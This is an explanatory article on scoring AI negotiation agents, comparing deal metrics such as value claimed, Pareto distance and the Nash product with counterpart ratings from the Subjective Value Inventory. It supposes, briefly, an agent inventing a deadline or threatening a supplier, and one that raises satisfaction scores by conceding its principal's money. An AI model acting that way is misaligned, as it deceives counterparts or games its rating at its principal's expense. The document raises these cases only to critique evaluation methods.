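# Counterpart satisfaction and subjective value as measures of AI negotiation agents

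## Two ways to score a negotiator: the deal and the other side's opinion

An AI negotiation agent is software, now usually built on a large language model, that bargains for a person or an organisation. Evaluators can score an agent by the terms it obtains or by asking the other party how it feels about the negotiation. Counterpart satisfaction is the everyday name for that opinion. The research term is subjective value, which covers a negotiator's perceptions and feelings about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. Psychologists developed the concept for human negotiators, and AI researchers now use it to rank AI agents.

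Such an evaluation involves three parties. The agent is the AI system that negotiates, the principal is the person or organisation it negotiates for, and the counterpart is the human or AI it negotiates with. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). In these deals, the company is the principal and the supplier is the counterpart.

The supplier still has to deliver the goods, may have to decide next year whether to renew, and talks to other buyers in the meantime. If the way the agent bargained affects any of this, the contract doesn't show the full value of the deal, and Walmart has a reason to care how the supplier felt. According to Elfenbein and Curhan's *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, the conventional wisdom is instead that the explicit terms of a deal are the only measure of performance, and that feelings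 afterwards are fleeting.

### Alternatives, impasses and trades

Any score for a deal needs a baseline. A party's BATNA, its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it falls back on if the negotiation ends without a deal, which is called an impasse. Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton introduced the term BATNA in their handbook *Getting to Yes*. In an experiment, the designers tell each side what its alternative is worth. Alternatives are harder to value outside the laboratory. In *What is BATNA?*, Subramanian describes a homeowner who nearly left his insurer for a policy 30% cheaper, but then read the fine print and found that his existing policy suited him better.

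In a distributive negotiation, the parties bargain over one issue, usually price, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a buyer's best alternative to a deal (BATNA) is to get a chair elsewhere for $100, and the seller's is to sell it elsewhere for $60. At a price of $75, the buyer gains $25 over their BATNA and the seller gains $15. At $90, the buyer gains $10 and the seller gains $30. The gains add up to $40 at every price.

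An integrative negotiation covers several issues that the parties rank differently, so they can make trades. *Expanding the Pie*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, gives a used-car sale as an example. The seller cares more about closing quickly than about the price, and the buyer wants flexibility over when to pay. Both are better off with a slightly higher price, a fast closing and flexible payment than with a deal on price alone. Negotiation researchers call this exchange of concessions across issues logrolling.

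### Scoring the deal

An invented example shows how the standard metrics work. An agent is buying cardboard boxes for a retailer, and its counterpart is the supplier's sales manager. They have to agree on a price and a delivery time. Points represent how much each side values each option, and a side's total is the sum of its points on the two issues.

| Issue | Option | Retailer's points | Supplier's points |
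| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per box | $1.00 | 40 | 0 |
| Price per box | $1.10 | 20 | 30 |
| Price per box | $1.20 | 0 | 60 |
| Delivery | 1 week | 60 | 0 |
| Delivery | 2 weeks | 30 | 20 |
| Delivery | 3 weeks | 0 | 40 |

The retailer's BATNA, an order from another supplier, is worth 30 points. The supplier's BATNA is worth 20.

The easy solution is a compromise that splits the difference on both issues, at $1.10 and two weeks, and gives each side 50 points. In a trade, the retailer gives way on price and the supplier on delivery, so they settle on $1.20 and one week. Compared with the compromise, the retailer loses 20 points on price and gains 30 on delivery, while the supplier gains 30 on price and loses 20 on delivery, so both end up with 60.

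The retailer and the supplier get *a* and *c* points from a deal, and their BATNAs are worth *a₀* and *c₀*.

| Metric | Formula | Compromise | Trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value claimed by the agent | *a* − *a₀* | 20 | 30 |
| Value claimed by the supplier | *c* − *c₀* | 30 | 40 |
| Value created | (*a* − *a₀*) + (*c* − *c₀*) | 50 | 70 |
| Distance from the Pareto frontier | smallest √((*a* − *a′*)² + (*c* − *c′*)²) over frontier deals (*a′*, *c′*) | 14.1 | 0 |
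| Nash product | (*a* − *a₀*) × (*c* − *c₀*) | 600 | 1,200 |

Conventions for the first three rows vary slightly. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), a study of a large competition between AI agents at MIT, measures value claimed against the BATNA when only a price is at stake. In integrative scenarios, it uses raw points instead and adds both sides' points to get value created. By that count, the compromise creates 100 points and the trade creates 120, so the gap is still 20.

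A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other. Five of the nine possible deals here are on the frontier, with totals (retailer first) of 100–0, 80–30, 60–60, 30–80 and 0–100. The 50–50 compromise is not on it, because both sides score higher with the trade. The distance in the table is the straight-line distance to the nearest frontier deal, as in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020).

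The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two sides' gains. It is zero if either side gets nothing beyond its BATNA. The deal with the highest product, called the Nash solution, is a common benchmark for fairness, and in this example it is the trade. Papers differ on whether to subtract the BATNA first. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) does so, but *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) multiplies the raw utilities. The choice can greatly change how two deals compare. At $1.20 and two weeks, the retailer gets 30 points, exactly its BATNA, and the supplier gets 80. The raw product is 2,400, close to the compromise's 2,500. With the BATNAs subtracted, the products are 0 for this deal and 600 for the compromise.

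Value created adds the two sides' points as though they were in the same unit, a weakness the Nash product avoids. Doubling all of the supplier's figures, including its BATNA, doesn't change its preferences, but the deal that gives the retailer nothing beyond its BATNA then beats the trade on value created, by 120 to 110. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) put each side's points on a common scale before adding them, with 0 for the walk-away point and 1 for that side's ideal deal.

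Deal rate, the number of deals divided by the number of negotiations, is meaningful only over a series of negotiations. How much an impasse hurts an agent's average score depends on how evaluators score impasses. Vaccaro and colleagues count an impasse as zero value claimed in price negotiations and as 500 points out of a possible 3,500 in integrative ones. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model negotiators, also scores an impasse at zero, and it gives a negative score to a deal beyond the agent's own limit, so accepting such a deal scores lower than walking away.

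Average utility over a series of negotiations is by far the most common metric for automated negotiators, according to *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), and some kinds of obstinacy already lower it. In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, an agent named HardlinerParty reached agreement in 49.6% of its sessions and averaged a utility of 0.496 for itself. Those figures are consistent with an agent that gets everything it wants half the time and nothing otherwise. ConcederParty reached agreement in 96.4% of its sessions and averaged 0.577. So a principal doesn't need a satisfaction survey to learn that an agent is losing deals by being too stubborn, and a survey is useful only if it measures something else.

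### What the terms leave out

Another possible deal for the boxes is $1.10 and one week, which gives the retailer 80 points and the supplier 30. The agent has now claimed 50 points over its BATNA, compared with 30 in the trade, and the deal lies on the Pareto frontier. The Nash product falls from 1,200 to 500, which reflects how lopsided the division is. But all these scores would be the same whether the agent got the deal by patient argument or by threats and an invented deadline. They also don't cover what happens after signing, when the supplier, which gained 10 points over its alternative, still has to make all the boxes.

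Hart and Schweitzer (2020), in *Getting to less*, tested how negotiating a wage can affect the work done afterward. They recruited 211 people to play an employee whose wage came out of an employer's budget of 500 points. In the negotiation condition, an accomplice of the experimenters followed a script that ended at an offer of 250 points. In the control condition, the accomplice stated a fixed wage of 250. Everyone then had up to seven minutes to count letters in strings of text. This work no longer affected the employee's pay, but participants believed the employer would earn 5 points for each correct string.

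People with the fixed wage completed 34.2 strings correctly on average, compared with 24.7 for people who had negotiated. The difference was worth nearly 48 points to the employer, about a fifth of the wage, and the agreed terms would not show it. In a second study, where the work was writing short essays, people who had negotiated wrote 96 words and the others wrote 133. In both studies, the people who had negotiated saw more conflict with the employer, and this perception statistically accounted for much of the drop in effort.

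This is good evidence that deal terms can misstate what a deal is worth, but weaker evidence for using satisfaction ratings. Hart and Schweitzer compared negotiating with not negotiating, so their result doesn't show that a kinder negotiator would have got more work out of people. When they later tested subjective value and perceived conflict together as explanations, perceived conflict was more strongly linked to performance. A principal worried about slack work might do better to ask the counterpart "did you see us as a competitor?" than "were you satisfied?".

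Manner matters more directly in some earlier experiments they review, where negotiators who had faced an angry counterpart were more likely to abandon an accepted deal for a competing offer. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) found that subjective value after one negotiation predicted the wish to negotiate with the same person again, and that economic results did not.

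### From human-agent games to tournaments

Negotiation has been a major topic of AI research since the early 1990s, as the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch noted at an AI summit of the Program on Negotiation (2025). Most of that work optimised the outcome. Researchers measured satisfaction where the counterpart was a person they could ask. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2024) lists customer satisfaction among the human evaluations used in work from 2015, and numbered rating scales in work from 2018.

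In *Subjective Perceptions in Wartime Negotiation* (2013), Wang, Pynadath and Marsella had 240 people bargain with a software agent over disputed territory, with war as the alternative to a settlement. After each game the players answered questions adapted from the Subjective Value Inventory (SVI), a questionnaire for human negotiators. Over 955 games, the territory players ended up with correlated only modestly with their ratings, from 0.11 for feelings about themselves to 0.35 for feelings about the outcome, where 1 is a perfect match. Players who took all the territory by military victory were less happy with the outcome than players who settled for a large share of it, so the ratings are not just a noisy measure of the score.

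The MIT competition of February 2025 made satisfaction a goal for contestants rather than just an outcome for researchers to observe. Its organisers told entrants in advance that they would judge agents on value claimed, value created, the impression left on the counterpart, and the number of turns taken. The counterparts, which were also AI agents, filled in the SVI. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

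Other studies from that year focused on economic outcomes and did not ask counterparts for their opinions. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the scenarios of an MBA negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students. Cosentino and colleagues scored final deals by deal rate, each side's utility, the sum of those utilities, and the distances to the Nash solution and the Pareto frontier.

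### A forecast or an obligation

People can have two quite different reasons for asking the counterpart to rate a negotiator, and the same rating may be useful for only one of them.

One reason for the principal to collect the other side's rating is that it may predict whether a supplier will deliver properly, renew the contract and speak well of the company. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu argue that it should in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, the 2006 paper that introduced the SVI. Negotiators almost never learn the best deal the other side would have accepted, so they judge their own success by feel and act on that judgment whether or not it is right. They also need goodwill to carry out a contract and settle disputes under it. On this view, a rating is useful only insofar as it predicts later conduct, so the principal has hardly any reason to collect one after a one-off cash sale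 between strangers.

The other reason is that the counterpart's experience matters for the counterpart's sake. Curhan and colleagues call subjective value "a good in itself", by which they mean that negotiators want it and will give up money to protect a relationship or to be treated with respect. The claim that a principal owes the counterpart decent treatment goes further. It is a moral claim, and it would apply to the cash sale as much as to a ten-year supply contract.

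If the principal owes the other side decent treatment, a satisfaction rating is only indirect evidence that it did so. Curhan and colleagues separate subjective value from goods such as justice, and observe that a negotiator can be pleased with an unfair advantage. An agent might also leave a supplier delighted with a bad deal. A principal who cares only about renewal could accept that while the supplier stays happy, but one who thinks it owes the supplier honesty could not.

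Both reasons are harder to apply when the counterpart is itself an AI agent in a one-shot negotiation, as in the MIT competition. There are no later dealings for its rating to predict, and it is at best unclear whether anyone can owe it anything. Its rating is useful mainly as an estimate of how a human in its place would have felt, so researchers need to test whether AI and human ratings match.

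## How the Subjective Value Inventory and shorter ratings work

The SVI has 16 questions, which a negotiator answers soon after a negotiation by circling numbers on a scale. Four questions are about the outcome, four about the negotiator's own conduct and pride, four about the process and four about the relationship with the other side. To score an AI agent, evaluators give the questionnaire to the counterpart and credit the agent with the result. Its designers, however, wanted to measure what the person answering got out of the negotiation, and nine of the questions don't mention the other side.

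### From open questions to 16 items

Curhan and colleagues began by asking 103 people what had mattered to them in past negotiations. They were 43 MIT undergraduates, 32 people who answered advertisements around Boston, and 28 union and management negotiators at a workshop. Each person described one business and one personal negotiation from the past year, listed every factor that had been important, and rated each from 1 to 7. The instructions defined negotiation broadly enough to include family arguments, and one participant had wanted a father to listen.

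Coders sorted the answers into 20 categories, ranging from money to saving face and religious duty. Participants mentioned the terms of the deal most often, but half listed no terms at all. Those who listed both terms and other factors rated them about equally important, at 5.38 and 5.31 for business negotiations. Curhan and colleagues think this suggests that researchers may badly underrate subjective outcomes. The same result would also be expected if participants were reluctant to admit that they cared only about money, a weakness of self-reports that Curhan and colleagues acknowledge.

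To find out which of the 20 categories belonged together, the researchers wrote two examples of each on cards, and 15 members of the Program on Negotiation sorted the 40 cards into as many piles as they liked. The distance between two cards was the number of people who put them in different piles. A cluster analysis, which groups items that lie close together, gave four groups: outcome, self, process and relationship. Process and relationship were two halves of a larger group that the researchers named rapport. The choice of four groups was partly a judgment call. These experts made about seven piles on average, and the researchers chose the number of groups partly by how easy the groups were to interpret.

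The researchers drafted 66 questions for the questionnaire and had 141 business students at Berkeley answer them about a recent negotiation. They kept four questions per group, choosing ones that were closely related to the rest of the group but still covered something the others did not. They then checked the questionnaire with a second sample of 272 business students at UCLA. Half answered about a salary negotiation they had just role-played in class, and half about a real negotiation of their own.

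Curhan and colleagues tested whether the answers reflected one general feeling about the negotiation or several separate ones. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, a model with a single factor scored 0.86 in the UCLA sample. A model with three factors (outcome, self and rapport) scored 0.91, and splitting rapport into process and relationship raised that to 0.92. So a general good or bad mood doesn't explain the answers well. The evidence for separating process from relationship is weaker, and they say they kept the two apart for theoretical reasons.

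### The four subscales

The instrumental outcome subscale covers the terms of the deal. Respondents rate how satisfied they are with what they got and with the balance between the two sides. They also report whether they felt they had lost and whether the terms fit an outside standard such as precedent or industry practice. They usually have to guess at the balance, because they rarely know what the deal is worth to the other side.

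The self subscale covers whether respondents lost face, acted on their own principles, behaved appropriately, and felt more or less competent as negotiators afterwards. On the questions about principles and appropriate behaviour, respondents rate their own conduct, so a supplier who stays courteous while an agent bullies him can truthfully give himself the highest rating on both.

For the process subscale, respondents rate whether the counterpart listened to them, whether it considered their wishes, whether the process was fair, and how easy it was to reach an agreement. The relationship subscale covers their overall impression of the counterpart, their trust in it, their satisfaction with the relationship, and whether the negotiation laid a good foundation for the future. When the counterpart is software, the last two items are ambiguous, because a supplier might answer about the purchasing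 agent or about the company behind it. Evaluators would do well to specify which they mean.

Most of the scales run from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "a great deal" or something similar, with 4 for "moderately". On the questions about competence and overall impression, 4 is neutral instead. If the negotiation didn't affect a supplier's confidence, the supplier should circle 4 for competence, which will usually lower an otherwise good self score even though nothing went wrong.

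### Scoring a completed questionnaire

A high number is bad on two of the questions, one about losing and one about losing face. The scorer reverses these answers by subtracting them from 8, so a 2 becomes a 6. The scorer then averages the four answers in each subscale, and then averages the four subscale scores.

Suppose the retailer's agent got the lopsided deal on boxes, at $1.10 and one week, which left the supplier only 10 points above its BATNA. The agent was polite throughout and explained why the retailer needed the boxes quickly. The supplier's sales manager might fill in the questionnaire like this:

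| Subscale | Question, in short | Answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Satisfied with own outcome | 3 | 3 |
| Outcome | Satisfied with the balance between the sides | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome | Felt they had lost (reversed) | 5 | 3 |
| Outcome | Terms fit an outside standard | 4 | 4 |
| Self | Lost face (reversed) | 2 | 6 |
| Self | Acted on own principles | 6 | 6 |
| Self | Felt more or less competent | 4 | 4 |
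| Self | Behaved appropriately | 6 | 6 |
| Process | Counterpart considered their wishes | 6 | 6 |
| Process | Counterpart listened | 7 | 7 |
| Process | Process was fair | 6 | 6 |
| Process | Agreement was easy to reach | 5 | 5 |
| Relationship | Overall impression of counterpart | 6 | 6 |
| Relationship | Trust in counterpart | 5 | 5 |
| Relationship | Satisfied with the relationship | 6 | 6 |
| Relationship | Good foundation for the future | 5 | 5 |

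The averages are 3.0 for outcome, 5.5 for self, 6.0 for process and 5.5 for relationship, and the overall score is 5.0. A scorer who forgot to reverse the two answers would get 3.5 for outcome and 4.5 for self, but the overall score would only fall to 4.9, so the mistake would be easy to miss from that score alone.

Respondents can also circle "NA" for a question that doesn't apply. The instructions encourage people to answer as much as they can even after an impasse, but a question about the terms of the agreement makes little sense when there isn't one. If the scorer averages the remaining answers in a subscale, each one counts for more, because the subscale still makes up a quarter of the total.

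The equal weights are a convention, since none of these studies measured how much each subscale should count. What people care about also differs from group to group. The union and management negotiators listed trust as a factor in 16.4% of the negotiations they described, compared with 4.7% for the students and 1.6% for the members of the public. These professional negotiators are probably the closest to the people a purchasing agent deals with, but the samples used to select and test the 16 questions were all students.

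The form has more than one version. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu's *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)* (2005), a classroom handout with a scoring key, uses a 5-point scale, so the scorer subtracts the two reversed answers from 6. Averages from this handout and the 7-point form aren't comparable without rescaling, because a 4 is one step from the top on the handout but the midpoint on the 7-point form. The handout also orders some questions differently. Elfenbein offers the questionnaire free for research and teaching.

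### How the subscales relate to each other and to the deal

The table below combines two sets of results from Curhan and colleagues. The reliabilities and the correlations between subscales come from the study that produced the questionnaire. The correlations with points come from a later class exercise, in which 104 MIT business students negotiated several issues in a sale of recycling equipment. The researchers compared each student's points with those of other students in the same role.

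| | Outcome | Self | Process | Relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with outcome | – | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with self | 0.54 | – | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with process | 0.70 | 0.49 | – | 0.83 |
| Correlation with relationship | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.83 | – |
| Correlation with points scored | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

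Reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly answers to the questions in a subscale correlate. The self subscale clearly has the lowest reliability. Curhan and colleagues suggest that feelings about oneself have several aspects, which seems right, since people can act on their principles and still lose face.

The process and relationship scales measure nearly the same thing in practice. They correlate at 0.83, and noise in the answers limits the correlation to about 0.86, given the scales' reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.88. If one agent scores slightly higher than another on process and slightly lower on relationship, the opposite results probably don't reflect a real difference between the agents.

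Only the outcome subscale had a statistically significant correlation with points. The correlation was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.42. That range includes the 0.35 that Wang and colleagues found for territory in their wartime game. The overall SVI score had a correlation of 0.12 with points, which is not significant.

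So the SVI measures something that the points don't, and the high reliability of three of its subscales means that it isn't just noise. But the figures suggest that people's feelings about their outcome are more closely related to how they felt about the other side (correlations of 0.70 and 0.72) than to how well they actually did (0.25). Some of that gap is an artefact, because answers that one person gives on the same form in one sitting tend to be correlated. The correlations also don't show which feeling comes first. A good deal might make the other side seem nicer, or a nice counterpart might make the deal seem better. Either way, evaluators shouldn't use a counterpart's satisfaction with its outcome as a substitute for calculating what it got.

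### Shorter ratings

Sixteen questions are a lot to answer after a ten-minute chat, and some research aimed at AI negotiators uses only one or two. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021) aimed to help agents predict how satisfied a negotiation partner will be. It used 1,030 text chats in which people played campsite neighbours and divided food, water and firewood. Afterwards, participants answered two questions on a 5-point scale: "How satisfied are you with the negotiation outcome?" and "How much do you like your opponent?"

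The students in the recycling exercise also rated their satisfaction with the settlement on a single 7-point scale. Curhan and colleagues report that this rating correlated 0.83 with the outcome subscale and 0.81 with the whole SVI. Its correlation with the relationship subscale was lower, at 0.61. An evaluator who only wants to know how the counterpart feels about the terms could probably use this question alone, but one who wants to know how the agent treated the counterpart would need the other questions too.

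Papers also use "satisfaction" to mean different things. *Anger Expression in Negotiation* measures it with two statements, one about being satisfied with the course of the negotiation and the other about having a good feeling about it. Neither mentions the outcome. A courteous agent that bargains hard might score well on those statements and badly on the question in the campsite study.

Liking is a rating of the counterpart rather than the deal, and the closest SVI question is the one about overall impression. *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* (Townsend, Kray and Delecourt, 2026) reanalysed the campsite chats and found that people liked women slightly more than men as partners, by about 0.11 points on the liking question, although the chats were anonymous. The gap in satisfaction was 0.06 points and not statistically significant, and the women's partners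 did not get significantly more or fewer points in the negotiation. Two questions that seem interchangeable may therefore produce different rankings of the same negotiators, though gaps this small are weak evidence of that.

Evaluators can ask about willingness to negotiate again in several formats, and the format affects how useful the answer is. In a business-school course that Townsend and colleagues also analysed, students were asked whether they would want to work with their partner again, and they said yes for 94.4% of women and 91.9% of men. When so many answers are yes, evaluators will struggle to tell good partners from average ones. They would need about 1,600 independent ratings of each of two AI agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the same 2.5-point difference at the 5% significance level.

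A graded scale allows finer answers. The recycling exercise used a 7-point scale that ran from preferring another partner to preferring this one, so students had to compare the partner with others. *Anger Expression in Negotiation* averages ratings of three statements, about being interested in negotiating with the buyer again, wanting to avoid doing so, and wanting to do business with the buyer in future. The second statement is negative, so its rating has to be reversed before averaging.

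A counterpart might also want to negotiate with an agent again because it is easy to exploit. Townsend and colleagues considered this possibility for human negotiators, so they asked separately about a future competitive negotiation, a future cooperative one, and having the person as a teammate. The preference for women appeared in all three. The teammate question seems especially useful for testing AI agents, because a supplier who exploited an agent has little reason to want it as a teammate.

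### A fair split and a fair procedure

Perceived fairness needs more care than the other short ratings, because there are two kinds. Distributive justice is fairness in what each party gets, and procedural justice is fairness in how they reach the decision. In the box example, the trade gave both sides 60 points, but the supplier would have good reason to resent it if the agent had invented a deadline to get the fast delivery. The supplier might also accept a lopsided deal after an open discussion with every chance to object. An evaluator who asks only "was the negotiation fair?" can't tell which kind the counterpart had in mind.

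In the SVI, the questions about balance and outside standards cover the split, and the question about a fair process covers the procedure. The balance question does not exactly measure fairness, since a supplier who is pleased with an unfair advantage could circle 7.

To see whether people distinguish distributive from procedural justice, Curhan and colleagues also had the students in the recycling exercise fill in a separate scale for each. Distributive justice correlated 0.62 with the outcome subscale and 0.57 with the process subscale. Procedural justice correlated 0.67 with process and 0.56 with outcome. The differences are in the expected direction but small.

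The negotiation experts who sorted the cards also made little distinction between a fair outcome and fair treatment. The cards for thinking the outcome is fair and feeling fairly treated were among the first to join in the cluster analysis, and both ended up in the group about the self. The researchers put fairness under outcome and process when they drafted the questions, partly on the basis of earlier research. That seems sensible, but the card-sorting doesn't support this part of the questionnaire.

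Counterparts may judge the fairness of the split by the fairness of the procedure, because they saw how the agent behaved but usually don't know what the deal was worth to the other side. An evaluator who knows both sides' points can calculate how even the split was without asking the counterpart. The counterpart's opinion is more useful on the procedure, which can't be scored this way, although an agent that invents a deadline without being caught will still seem fair.

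### Whose performance the average measures

The sales manager in the worked example gave the polite agent an overall score of 5.0. If another agent interrupted him, ignored what he said and then conceded nearly everything, he would get an excellent deal and think well of himself but poorly of the agent.

| Subscale | Polite agent, hard bargain | Rude agent, generous deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | 3.0 | 6.5 |
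| Self | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Process | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Relationship | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Overall | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The overall scores are identical, even though the two agents are very different. Half of the average reflects how the manager did, and the other half largely reflects how the agent treated him. Combining the two is reasonable for the SVI's original purpose, since a negotiator benefits from both a good deal and decent treatment. But it is a poor way to score an agent, because the agent can raise the outcome ratings by giving away its principal's money.

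The obvious remedy is to report the four subscales separately and rate the agent by its rapport score, which is the average of process and relationship. Here the rapport score is 5.75 for the polite agent and 3.5 for the rude one. Townsend and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They had 371 people read campsite chats, imagine being one of the negotiators, and fill in an SVI measure. Participants' wish to deal with their partner again, in any of the three roles, was linked to their feelings about the relationship and the process. Their feelings about the self and the outcome added little or nothing. Because participants only imagined the negotiation, the study doesn't show whether such ratings predict real dealings.

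Rapport also depends on more than the agent's behaviour. It is easier to reach an agreement when the two sides' limits are compatible and far from conflicting, which no agent controls. The self subscale partly reflects the agent as well as the respondent, since an agent can humiliate someone or make them feel incompetent. In the same study, people gave higher ratings on all four subscales when their partner was a woman, although they didn't know her gender. The gap was largest for relationship (0.49 points) and smallest for self (0.24), so all four subscales reflect the other party, but to different degrees.

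Evaluators who only want to measure the agent could ask about it more directly. The business students in the course rated their partners on "How effective was your partner at building trust?", which is about the partner. The SVI question is whether the negotiation made the respondent trust the counterpart, and a suspicious person might say no even after dealing with an honest agent.

Some people are also easier to please than others. Curhan and colleagues found no significant correlations between SVI scores and the personality traits they measured, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism. But *On the relative importance of individual level characteristics* (2018) reports that individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in subjective outcomes as the particular pairing of negotiators did. In such studies, individual differences normally include both how people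 tend to feel after any negotiation and how they tend to make others feel. Evaluators want to measure how an agent makes others feel, but the ratings also depend on how its counterparts tend to feel anyway. If one agent happens to face cheerful suppliers and another faces grumpy ones, their ratings will differ even if they behave identically. Each agent should therefore negotiate with the same counterparts, or with enough randomly assigned ones for the differences to even out.

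## What satisfaction ratings predict about later dealings

A retailer that collects ratings from its suppliers wants to know whether a satisfied supplier will treat it better next year. The main evidence that feelings after a negotiation affect later results comes from three studies by Jared Curhan, one of the SVI's designers, and colleagues. All three mostly compare negotiators' feelings with the same negotiators' later attitudes and results. If a supplier's sales manager leaves one negotiation satisfied and therefore does well in the next, the supplier benefits, but the retailer benefits only if the manager's satisfaction leads him to do something for it, such as renewing the contract or delivering on time.

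### Job offers and second rounds

Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed employees about their job offer negotiations and, a year later, about their attitudes. Employees with higher subjective value from the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and had less intention of leaving. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these attitudes, including satisfaction with pay.

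Both the feelings and the later attitudes were the employee's. But the employee was also the employer's counterpart, and replacing people who leave costs an employer money. So an employer whose AI agent negotiates salaries would have some reason to care how candidates rate the agent.

The evidence for this is indirect. Some people who intend to stay will leave anyway, and a survey can't separate the effect of the negotiation from other causes. People who are easily pleased will tend to rate both the negotiation and the job highly. A considerate company will also tend to treat people well both during hiring and afterwards, so a pleasant negotiation may only be a sign of a good employer. In that case, an employer couldn't expect the same benefit from a polite AI agent, because the agent's politeness wouldn't make the job better.

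The two-round study that Curhan and colleagues published in 2010 measured economic results as well as attitudes. Negotiators who reported higher subjective value after the first round got better individual and joint results in the second. Both findings held after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results. This control makes it less likely that the findings only reflect skilled negotiators enjoying themselves and continuing to do well, but it doesn't rule that out, because the result of a single negotiation is a rough measure of skill.

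The finding about combined results may seem to show that a negotiator's good feelings also help the other side, but it doesn't. Suppose that suppliers who were happier after the first round score 10 points more in the second. The retailer's results could then go any of three ways:

| Change for the supplier | Change for the retailer | Change in the combined result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +10 | +5 | +15 |
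| +10 | 0 | +10 |
| +10 | −5 | +5 |

The supplier's result and the combined result improve in every row, as in the study, but the retailer gains only in the top row. If the second negotiation were about price alone, the supplier's 10 points would come entirely from the retailer. An agent that left the supplier happy would then make the next negotiation harder for its own principal.

To find out which row is right, researchers would have to compare one side's ratings after the first round with the other side's points in the second. A two-round study that collected ratings and points from both sides would already contain the data.

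The study's other main finding, on the wish to negotiate again, is more directly useful for scoring an agent. Each negotiator is the other's counterpart, so the finding means that a counterpart with high subjective value is more likely to want to come back, which matters to a principal that hopes for renewals. But the finding covers only what people want, and a supplier who wants to return may still get a better offer elsewhere.

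### From a negotiator's feelings to an agent's score

Researchers sometimes cite these results without specifying whose feelings they mean. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose experiments that vary an AI agent's warmth (its friendliness and empathy) and its dominance (how assertively it pursues its own interests). The outcomes they suggest optimising include counterpart subjective value, value claimed and value created. They cite the two-round study as evidence that subjective value from one negotiation predicts better economic outcomes in the next. They leave open whether an agent will do better next time if it pleases its counterpart now, and ask whether warmth brings little economic advantage at first but compounds as trust builds. A reader could easily take the citation to mean that pleasing the counterpart does help the agent later.

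Townsend and colleagues write that the two-round result suggests that "creating" subjective value early can bring financial rewards later, and they use this to argue that negotiators benefit from being popular partners. But the two-round study linked the good feeling to the later results of the negotiator who had it, not those of the counterpart who created it.

The distinction between a negotiator's own satisfaction and the counterpart's matters more for AI agents than for people. A person who leaves a negotiation satisfied may be more confident or more open in the next one. According to Vaccaro and Curhan, AI agents don't have this spillover, and an agent that has just faced a hostile counterpart can start its next negotiation exactly as it started the last. If so, any later benefit of satisfaction to the agent's principal has to come through the counterpart.

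Some evidence suggests that people adjust how they bargain according to how they fared before. Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, found that a profitable or unprofitable exchange changed people's feelings, motives and opening positions in a later negotiation over several issues. They explain this by the norm of reciprocity, because gains and losses give people a motive to settle scores. A supplier that did badly last year might therefore open with a tougher demand to the retailer this year.

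However, the earlier exchanges in that study differed in whether they were profitable. An evaluator can usually estimate a supplier's profit or loss from the terms of the deal, without a questionnaire. The finding is a good reason to care whether the supplier gained from the last deal, but it doesn't show that an agent's courtesy can make up for a bad deal.

### Pride before the next negotiation

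Satisfaction can also hurt a negotiator's later results. *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations* (Becker and Curhan, 2018) reports two studies of people who negotiated several times in a short period with a different counterpart each time. One was a laboratory study with students, and the other was a field study with employees who negotiated as part of their jobs. In both, people with higher subjective value from one negotiation got worse economic results in the next.

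The researchers had expected both pride and anger to carry over into later dealings. Statistically, pride explained part of the effect in the laboratory and all of it in the field, while anger did not explain it in either setting. In *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction*, Walsh reports Curhan's explanation that people can attribute a success to an easy counterpart or to their own talent, and that those who credit their talent feel proud and may let their guard down.

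The employees in the field study negotiated fuel prices for a shipping company. According to Walsh, those who went home proud of an apparent victory negotiated normally after a night's sleep. Curhan recommends that negotiators take a break between negotiations or, if they can't, ask themselves what went well and what they would do differently.

The effect could easily occur among people who deal with purchasing agents. MIT Sloan names sales representatives and purchasing managers among those who go straight from one deal to the next. Suppose a sales manager agrees terms with a retailer's agent in the morning and leaves proud of his performance. He may then concede too much to another customer in the afternoon, which hurts the supplier but doesn't affect the retailer. By the time the sales manager negotiates with the retailer's agent again, perhaps a year later, the pride will have worn off.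 The study therefore gives a principal little reason to avoid pleasing counterparts, unless the principal cares about the supplier's other business.

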